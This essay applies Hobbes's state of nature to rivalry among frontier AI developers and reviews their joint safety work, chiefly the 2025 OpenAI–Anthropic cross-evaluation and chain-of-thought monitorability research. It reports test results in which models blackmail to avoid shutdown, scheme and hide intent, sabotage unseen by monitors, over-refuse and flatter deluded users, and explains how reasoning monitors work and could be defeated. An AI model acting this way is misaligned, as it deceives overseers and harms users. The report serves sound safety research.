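# Cooperation and restraint among rival frontier AI developers: the evidence

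## The claim that AI developers are in a war of all against all

Frontier AI developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, compete hard for customers, researchers and prestige, while several of their leaders warn that the technology could do enormous harm. Some writers compare this rivalry to the "war of all against all", Thomas Hobbes's name for life without a common power. If the comparison is accurate, promises between these companies are worth little, and only an authority above all of them could make them slow down or take more care. Otherwise, they can do some of this on their own.

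As of December 2026, the main frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Both companies filed for a stock-market listing in June, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). By November, d'Ancona (2026) was writing about Anthropic's "trillion-dollar IPO" in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Google and Meta fund their AI work largely from advertising. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. DeepSeek is Chinese and releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or modify.

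### Hobbes's argument

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes tries to work out how people would live without a government. He first argues that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes, so when two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

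Anyone who plants, sows or builds must therefore expect others to come and take the result. Hobbes says the most reasonable response is anticipation, which means overpowering others before they grow dangerous. Because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would happily stay within "modest bounds" have to expand, since they cannot survive for long if they only defend themselves. This is probably the step in the chapter that matters most for AI, because it explains how a cautious company could end up racing.

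Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, his word for distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Gain, distrust and glory are all easy to find among AI companies. The share offerings give some idea of the gain at stake. Schneier and Sanders recall that the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, distrusted what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and that each group presented its laboratory as the one people could trust. Glory and distrust are hard to separate in the quarrel between chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater".

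On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Altman wrote that day that OpenAI had tried the problem because of online rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a similar one, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". The mathematician Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, takes this as proof that the companies were listening to each other and not to mathematicians. But Altman wrote in the same post that OpenAI had proposed a joint release with a rival team, then offered to let that team go first, and that the team's Anthropic member would not talk. This is one side's version of a bitter dispute over credit, but it includes an offer of cooperation alongside the glory and distrust, all within a single week.

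### War as a disposition

Hobbes says that people are in a condition of war when no common power keeps them "all in awe". He defines war as a "known disposition" to fight, which lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary", even when people are not fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

Hobbes's definition of war makes the claim harder to refute than it looks. A joint project between two AI companies does not disprove it, because he expected peaceful intervals within a war. But one lawsuit or one poached researcher does not establish a war either, and neither does secrecy. Hobbes notes that people lock their doors and chests even where there are laws and armed officers, which he takes to show what they think of one another. By his own definition, though, people who live under laws and armed officers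 are at peace. Guarded laboratories are therefore evidence of distrust, but war in his sense also requires a lack of assurance that peace will hold.

Hobbes thought that without assurance of peace there would be "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain", and so no farming, shipping, imported goods, large buildings, arts or letters, and life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Taken literally, this is plainly false of AI companies. They raise huge sums, build, and trade, even with one another. They also operate under states with courts and police.

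A defender of the comparison can find a reply in the same chapter. Hobbes admits that there may never have been a time when all individuals lived in such a war, but he says that kings always have. With no power above them, they are in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries. Their subjects still work and trade, so the general misery does not follow. AI companies look much more like these kings than like Hobbes's lone individuals.

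This narrower reading makes the claim more plausible. A court will enforce a sales contract between two AI companies, but neither company has assurance that the other will hold back a dangerous model or keep to a limit on how fast it builds. The historian Ferguson (2026) described roughly this situation in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He wrote of "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only money and physics constraining either. Courts are not much help in enforcing even a sales contract between an American developer and DeepSeek.

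### Alliances do not settle it either

Two chapters later, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the fool, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that in a condition of war nobody can survive without "the help of confederates". Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat allies can join or stay in an alliance only if its members make a mistake, and it would be foolish to stake one's life on their mistakes. So alliances exist in the state of nature, and sensible people have a selfish reason to be loyal to them.

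Hobbes defends keeping an agreement where the other side has already done its part, or where some power can force it to. When neither side has acted yet and no power can enforce their promises, he counts the agreement as invalid if either side has reason to fear that the other will default. A developer that goes first by delaying a product for safety's sake has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, even if a rival that has already benefited from the delay would have some reason to reciprocate.

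Two American companies that share information to stay ahead of a Chinese one are doing what Hobbes would expect. Evidence against him would have to show one company cooperating first, at a real sacrifice and with no guarantee that its rival would reciprocate. The rival would then have to reciprocate, and both would have to keep cooperating when cheating would have benefited them more.

### Three versions of the claim

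People who describe AI companies in these terms do not all mean the same thing. It helps to give the versions names:

- **The pure version.** Without a sovereign over them, AI companies cannot cooperate reliably at all.
- **The fragile version.** They do cooperate, and sometimes at a cost, but the cooperation gives way when the stakes rise.
- **The state-backed version.** Cooperation can last, but only in the shadow of a state that enforces it, threatens something worse or at least permits it.

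*Thomas Hobbes vs Andy Clark on AI*, an imagined dialogue, contains the most explicit statement of the pure version of this claim. Its "Hobbes" calls the race among laboratories a state of nature, in which diffidence, "the fear that to slow is to be overtaken", drives each builder. He concludes that only a common power could end it. The dialogue is a literary exercise and provides no evidence about any company.

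Some commentators come close to this claim without using Hobbes's vocabulary. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, writes that the laboratories are more afraid than ever and that "none of them can stop", and traces this to the way each was founded. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) portrays companies and nations that feel they must build quickly "to secure their positions and survive", which leaves everyone worse off. Its diagnosis nearly matches the full claim, but it also suggests policies for easing the race, so it does not treat the race as inescapable.

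The fragile version is more common in journalism. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) points out that when one company refuses a use of its models on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. Some companies' own rules reflect a similar expectation, with competitor clauses that let them loosen safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Leo Gao as saying that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", which suggests that Gao thinks coordination is possible but hasn't happened yet.

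Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) presents the state-backed version, in which the heads of the laboratories see a race that none of them can safely slow alone and ask governments and rivals to impose restraint. *AI and Leviathan*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a more theoretical reason. It interprets Hobbes's case for a sovereign as resting on a kind of negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. If that is right, a state has a role even when the companies trust one another, because most of the people who bear the risk have no part in the companies' decisions.

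*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies that share safety information directly may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so they need a government or private governing body to act as an intermediary. Unlike the people in Hobbes's war of all against all, AI developers already live under a common power, and its laws are one of the obstacles to their cooperation.

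Two writers turn the picture around. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants would love to stop battling each other and to have protection from China, and that their talk of danger may get them both. On this view cooperation among rivals is easy enough, and the public should be suspicious of it. Gamburd, for his part, casts the companies as competing Leviathans, would-be sovereigns over mathematics, and thinks mathematicians are safer with two than with one. He agrees with Hobbes that "covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". The sword he has in mind belongs to no state, however: mathematicians can refuse to accept a company's results. (Not everyone who brings Hobbes into AI is writing about rivalry. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, use him to ask what makes the governance of AI legitimate.)

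Different versions of the claim call for different remedies. Someone who holds the pure version has a strong reason to want a single authority over AI development, or even a single developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging Western work on artificial general intelligence into one project and concludes, with great uncertainty, that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. If rivals can restrain one another even part of the time, there is less reason to risk that concentration.

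### Five questions to ask of each case

Motives are mostly invisible from outside, so it is better to ask about conduct. Five questions do most of the work:

1. **What did it cost?** Cheap gestures are compatible with every version.
2. **Did rivals return it?** A company that goes first and gets nothing back is in the position Hobbes warned about.
3. **Did it last when incentives changed?** This is the nearest thing to a test of "assurance".
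4. **Who enforced it?** The answer might be a state, a contract, customers, employees or nobody.
5. **Who was left out?** An arrangement against an outsider may be no more than a confederacy.

In a hypothetical case, two companies, Alder and Birch, sell competing models. Researchers at Alder discover a string of text that switches off the safeguards in both models. Alder could fix its own model, say nothing and wait for Birch's customers to find out. Instead, it warns Birch privately and delays its next launch by six weeks to give Birch time to fix its model.

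The case is informative because Alder delayed its launch by six weeks. If it had sent the warning and launched on schedule, it would have given up very little, and nobody could learn much from the example. Suppose that in the spring Birch finds another shared flaw and does the same for Alder. That would be hard to reconcile with the pure version of the claim that developers are in a war of all against all, because Alder acted first with no assurance that Birch would reciprocate, and Birch then did so even though it meant delaying its own launch.

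By autumn, Alder is a month away from selling shares to the public, Birch has just taken Alder's largest customer, and Alder's researchers find a third flaw. If Alder warns Birch and waits again, though no law or contract requires it to, that would count heavily against the pure version and somewhat against the other two. If Alder keeps quiet this time, the fragile version fits best. A defender of the pure version could reasonably object that cooperation that ends at the first real temptation was never reliable. The difference between those two versions is small, but the more each side gave up in the earlier exchanges, the less natural it is to say they never cooperated.

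Suppose instead that Alder gives the third warning because a regulator fines companies that conceal shared flaws. That supports the state-backed version, but it doesn't show what Alder would have done without the fine. If the pressure came from large customers who refuse to buy from companies that hide flaws, the enforcer would not be a state, which is closer to Gamburd's idea than to Hobbes's.

A third company, Cedar, publishes an open-weight model with the same flaws, and neither Alder nor Birch ever tells Cedar about them. Alder and Birch then look more like the confederates Hobbes describes in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, and their two years of faithful warnings to each other are weaker evidence against him than they seemed. If the two companies later use their private channel to agree on prices, Doctorow's suspicion was right.

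## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". Either company could have refused to take part. The evaluation resembles the warnings that Alder and Birch exchanged in the hypothetical case, except that neither company delayed a launch for it.

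OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. The Claude models can also reason before answering, and OpenAI left this feature on in most of its tests.

### What each company gave the other

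OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a public API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests directly to a model and that Anthropic was already selling access to. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters that would have interrupted tests. Ordinary customers can't get these safeguards relaxed, so this was the part of the exchange that needed the rival's help. OpenAI notes that developers commonly relax such safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities.

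The exercise carried little commercial risk for either company. Neither showed the other an unreleased model, so neither had a launch at stake. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* points out that both had newer models on sale (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1) by the time the reports came out. It is easier to let a competitor criticise a model that has already been replaced.

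The tests carried some risk of embarrassment, though, and for OpenAI the risk was more than trivial. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, were suing the company. They claimed that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had confirmed their son's suicidal thoughts, as Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* recounts. Anthropic was about to publicly describe the failings of GPT-4o and other models.

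Publishing on the same day also removed most of the danger Hobbes saw in going first, because neither company had to expose its rival's faults, or have its own exposed, and then wait to see what the other would do.

Both companies warn against reading too much into the results. They tested what a model tends to try when it gets the chance, in situations they had deliberately made difficult, so a failure rate of 10% does not mean a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations. OpenAI adds that each company knew its own models far better than the other's, which rules out an exact comparison.

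### OpenAI's tests of Claude

A chatbot should follow its built-in policies first, then the instructions of the product's developer, then those of the user. This order is called the *instruction hierarchy*. To test it, OpenAI hid a password in the system message, the standing instructions that a user does not normally see, and tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They still failed occasionally. In one run, Opus 4 recognised the trick and decided not to reveal the password, but included it in its explanation for refusing.

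A related test checked whether models kept following the system message when a user pushed for something else over several turns. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3. Some of the recorded failures were sensible behaviour. For example, when a system message told the models to speak only in poems and a user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction, every model gave plain medical advice instead. OpenAI regards this as a success, although it counts as a failure under the test's rules.

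*Jailbreaking* means manipulating a model into producing content that its developer forbids. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways and had an automatic grader score the answers for harmfulness. Its main measure covers only the tenth of attempts that produced the most harmful answers, so a model cannot score well by resisting only the weak attempts. The reasoning models from both companies resisted well, with a few failures each. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak.

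OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, but when OpenAI's researchers reviewed a large sample of the errors, they concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to keep certain groups out of an apartment building. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed, while Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully and the grader marked it as having complied. Some of the Claude models' successes were also doubtful, since they seem to have resisted a few requests in less common languages only because they didn't understand them.

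OpenAI also asked the models to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer, and then tried to argue the models out of it. Calm, plausible excuses often worked, but far-fetched ones failed against every model. o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 without reasoning. Sonnet 4 even beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, which is odd given how much reasoning seemed to help elsewhere.

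The *scheming* tests checked for covert misconduct, such as lying or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI designed them with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In each of 13 simulated work settings, a model had to act over many steps with conflicting goals. In one, a supervisor grants access to a powerful tool only if the model promises not to use it, and the model later finds that the tool would produce a much better result. In another, the model is given an impossible programming task and can either admit this or claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each setting 100 times per model, counted how often the model schemed, and averaged the 13 rates.

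Sonnet 4 and o3 were the least deceptive on average. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini did about as badly. Overall, the two companies' models were almost equally deceptive, but the deception was easier to see in some models than in others. o3 tended to write in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, whereas Opus 4 did similar things while avoiding words that would give it away. Some models also remarked in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to trust.

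### Refusing questions and getting them wrong

OpenAI's fourth family of tests measured *hallucination*, the invention of false facts. In one test, the models were asked for details about real people, such as birth dates and doctoral advisers, and a single error made the whole answer count as wrong. The other, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions with one correct answer each. The models had to answer from memory. OpenAI says these questions are almost trivial for current models with web access.

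The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, typically saying that they had no reliable information. In the test about people, they refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. Because o3 and o4-mini refused less, they made more errors, but o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models. On SimpleQA, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

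That last detail matters a good deal. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and each get 40% of their answers right. (The numbers are invented, but they follow the published pattern.)

| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Bold model | 10 | 36 | 54 | 40% |

The two models are equally accurate on the questions they answer, but one answers three times as many, so it gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many false ones. Which model ranks higher depends on whether we count correct answers or false ones.

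Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the cautious model scores 12 − 18*c* and the bold one 36 − 54*c*. The bold model scores higher when *c* is less than two thirds. Above that, the cautious model scores higher, but both scores are negative, so a model that refused all 100 questions would beat them both. A low hallucination rate therefore has little value by itself.

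Refusing helps most when a model refuses the questions it would have answered wrongly. OpenAI's figures for music, the topic on which the Claude models refused most, suggest that the models had difficulty singling these out. Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions and got about half of the rest right, which is roughly 19 right and 19 wrong per 100 questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got about a quarter of the rest right, or roughly 5 right and 14 wrong. Sonnet 4 therefore made 5 fewer errors per 100 questions but also gave 14 fewer correct answers. Sonnet 4 may be less accurate on music in general, but despite its higher refusal rate, the answers it did give were no more reliable than Opus 4's.

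Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the best balance probably lay somewhere in between, with OpenAI's models refusing more often and Anthropic's less.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on open-ended exploration. Its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes agents built on Claude that held thousands of simulated conversations with the tested models. A separate investigator agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could do something harmful on its own initiative, such as leaking documents or denying someone medical care. This approach can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but its results are harder to summarise as a score.

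The models differed most in their willingness to help with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to assist simulated users who wanted to make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often after little more than a request. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as finding GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect". o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious, while Opus 4 resisted fairly well but not always.

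Every model showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models endorsed the delusions of simulated users, some of whom were paranoid. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did this most often, usually after pushing back at first.

The *whistleblowing* tests showed a model evidence of large-scale crime in the organisation it worked for and gave it broad permission to act. All the models occasionally reported the crime unprompted, Opus 4 slightly more often than the others. Whether this is a fault is debatable. An employee who did the same might deserve praise, but a model can misread the evidence, and whoever deployed it may not expect it to contact anyone.

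To test for *self-preservation*, Anthropic put models in situations where someone planned to shut them down and they had a clear opportunity to blackmail that person. Every model it tested sometimes attempted blackmail. This is the starkest result in either report, and the one that depends most on an artificial set-up.

Anthropic tested for *undermining oversight* with SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model tries to carry out a hidden harmful job alongside its official one without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributes this mainly to their being better at long tasks in general, since a model must be able to finish the official job to sabotage it subtly. After allowing for general ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

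Anthropic also counted unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate, at about 4% in some extreme scenarios, while Sonnet 4 stayed below 1%. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, however, the Claude models were the ones that refused too much. A model can therefore be cautious about facts but relaxed about odd requests, or the reverse.

Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it measured. It was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

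### How a company's own tests tilt the result

A company usually develops a safety test by attacking its own models, which can make a rival's model look better than it is. Suppose two equally robust models each give in to 10% of all possible tricks, but not to the same ones. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, work on the first model and keep 100 tricks that succeed. When they replay those tricks, the first model fails every time and the second fails about ten times.

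Human red-teamers found the prompts for OpenAI's test of conflicts between system and user messages by working on particular OpenAI models. OpenAI then replayed the prompts on Claude, and it says that Claude's lead was therefore to be expected. SimpleQA's questions were likewise meant to be hard for ChatGPT, and most of the scheming scenarios were aimed at OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. A developer's tests can also favor its own models, because it may train its next model against the weaknesses those tests exposed.

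Differences between the two companies' systems made it harder to compare their models fairly. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommended way of using its API, and it admits that this may have held back the reasoning models. Some of Anthropic's tests also involve writing the first words of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do. OpenAI's models can take a separate developer message, and o3 scored above 0.98 with one in the maths-tutor test. The Claude models have no equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out of the comparison, which lowered its own models' scores somewhat.

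OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, because they tend to redirect a request instead of flatly refusing it. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of its material, which could favour answers that sound like Claude's. Every score also depends on a view of what good behaviour is. A company that values caution will probably be more pleased with a 70% refusal rate than one that wants its model to be useful.

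OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided using the exercise as advertising, even though each chose its tests and wrote up its rival's results. OpenAI reported that Claude beat OpenAI's best models on instruction hierarchy, and Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4.

Unfamiliar tests are also the main benefit of such an exchange. OpenAI found many of Anthropic's tests close to its own priorities, but some covered topics it had not focused on, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior".

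### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

On 29 July 2025, around the end of the testing period, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude for violating its terms of service. WIRED first reported this three days later. The terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", train competing models or copy the service, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

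Christopher Nulty, a spokesperson for Anthropic, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models for comparison and to improve safety was "industry standard". WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety.

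Hannah Wong of OpenAI called the decision "disappointing", given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. At that point, OpenAI had not retaliated by cutting off Anthropic's access.

Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to The American Bazaar. If OpenAI had only been running comparisons, this exemption would cover nearly everything it described, so the disagreement must have been about other uses as well. OpenAI's engineers may also have been using Claude Code to build their own product, as Nulty's statement implies, but neither company has published usage records that would confirm or rule this out.

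Briefly reports that both companies said the cut-off had nothing to do with the joint tests, and they went ahead with publication four weeks later. In its report, OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers for their collaboration. This is modest evidence against the pure version of the war of all against all, because two rivals finished a joint project despite a public quarrel over a breach of contract in the middle of it. The evidence would be stronger if the quarrel had come earlier. By the end of July most of the testing was presumably done, leaving only the write-up and publication, so a company that pulled out would have saved little and looked bad.

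### Testing a rival without its help

Developers also test one another's models without any agreement to do so. In June 2025, just as the joint exercise was starting, Anthropic published experiments on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one scenario, a model could cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the models did so when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans, in a set-up Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived".

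Much more work of this kind has followed. Anthropic describes a study, led by participants in its fellowship programme, that tested models from four companies in more than 300,000 scenarios where two principles conflict. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released an open test tool with results on 16 models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added case studies of frontier models from different companies sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

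One-sided tests can be just as informative for the public, but they are weak evidence of cooperation. The tested company does not have to agree to anything, relax a safeguard or test anything in return, and it may not know about the experiment until it reads the results. A company can publish a rival's failures with good motives and still be in Hobbes's war. One-sided testing can also depend on the rival's tolerance if commercial terms bar competitors from certain uses of a model, as OpenAI found in July 2025.

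### A second agreement that fell through

Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both wanted to repeat the exercise with later models and on more subjects, and hoped other developers would adopt the idea. As of December 2026, neither company has published a second round. There is also no public sign that Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek has taken part in a comparable exchange, or that any two frontier developers have tested each other's models before release.

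OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second agreement, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Earlier that year, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. According to a summary of the terms by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each side would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data. The draft therefore covered no broader a range of models than the 2025 exercise, but unlike that exercise it would have been enforceable in court.

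The companies dropped the proposed testing agreement, and neither has explained why. Ehsan (2026), writing for investors in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests some risks that may have deterred their lawyers. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks and collects answers it could use for distillation, training its own model on the other's outputs. And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger, an injured customer can use the warning in court. Ehsan argues that voluntary testing arrangements will tend to be unstable because a company can avoid creating such a record by staying out.

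These are plausible guesses, but the companies went ahead in 2025 despite most of these risks. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since the draft dealt with data retention. Liability may have mattered more in a year when both companies were preparing to go public. If so, the case fits the fragile version of the claim quite well, because the companies cooperated when it was easy and informal and stopped when it would have created obligations. But the actual reasons are unknown, and a simple disagreement over wording would also fit the facts.

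In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed a more demanding scheme, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security and review one another's models before release, with government as a last resort. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan* that Musk returned to the idea in September. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Testing before release would be much better evidence of restraint than anything in the 2025 exercise, because a bad result from a rival's tests could cost a company weeks of sales.

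OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such work need not involve testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also expanded their work with outside evaluators (Huo, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). One of them, METR, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Outside evaluators give a company much of what it would get from a rival's tests, without requiring it to show a competitor where its models fail.

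## Safety research published jointly or shared with rivals

In July 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models, researchers from both companies published a paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought is a useful way to catch misbehaviour, but one that developers could easily lose. Its 41 authors include six people from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, eleven from Google DeepMind and one from Meta, as well as academics, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and people from independent organisations. None are from xAI or DeepSeek.

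### Why written reasoning can reveal bad intentions

A reasoning model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before it answers or acts. A second AI system, called a monitor, can read this text and flag anything suspicious so the developer can block the action or investigate. In experiments, models that cheated on a task often wrote something like "Let's hack" first.

A model can write down something so incriminating partly because developers mostly reward reasoning models for reaching the right result, without rewarding or penalizing the steps. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on the steps to look innocent, though it does push a model's answers to look helpful and harmless.

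Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a word or part of a word. This limits how many steps a model can do in a row before it has to write something down and read it back, using the text as memory, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must therefore go through the text. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that all of it does, or that every dangerous act takes much reasoning. On easier tasks, models may still write out their reasoning from habit, but less reliably than when the task requires it.

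Several training choices could make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers greatly scale up training that rewards only results, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, it may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. Newer architectures also let a model do more of its reasoning internally, as numbers that nobody can read.

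### What the paper asks for and what it would cost

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to devise standard tests of monitorability (how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning), publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training.

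These requests are mild. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to "consider" monitorability, and accept that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if the model became much better aligned. They set no minimum score. The paper is also not binding, since it gives its authors' views and not necessarily those of their employers.

Holding back on design may be a significant sacrifice for a developer, unlike publishing a score. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, describes looped transformers, which run information through the same block of layers several times without writing any text in between. Studies have found that they can match ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. A company that gave this up while its rivals did not would be at a serious disadvantage. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy through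 distillation.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI show in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a developer can often replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power per answer. They call this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

Davies and Bearman (2026) suggest in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that each company may hesitate to accept such burdens without assurance that its competitors will too.

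### What the companies have measured

Within three months, Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which uses an AI grader to score whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. The paper includes the grader's full instructions so that other developers can use them.

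OpenAI followed in December 2025 with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which announced the work by Guan and colleagues. Their score for a monitor is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating, that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without that property that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. The score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates.

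Guan and colleagues found most frontier models fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length. A monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI's own models tended to score higher than its rivals', but OpenAI wrote the tests, so this result warrants the same caution as the 2025 cross-evaluation.

By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all publishing some figures on monitorability. Davies and Bearman checked their disclosures against five indicators:

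- outside access to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it matches what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much reading the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions

No company reported on all five, although at least one company reported on each. The companies use different tests and definitions, which makes their figures hard to compare. So they have largely done what the joint paper asked on publication, but they have not agreed on standard tests. The audit did not cover Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

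### Accidents in training

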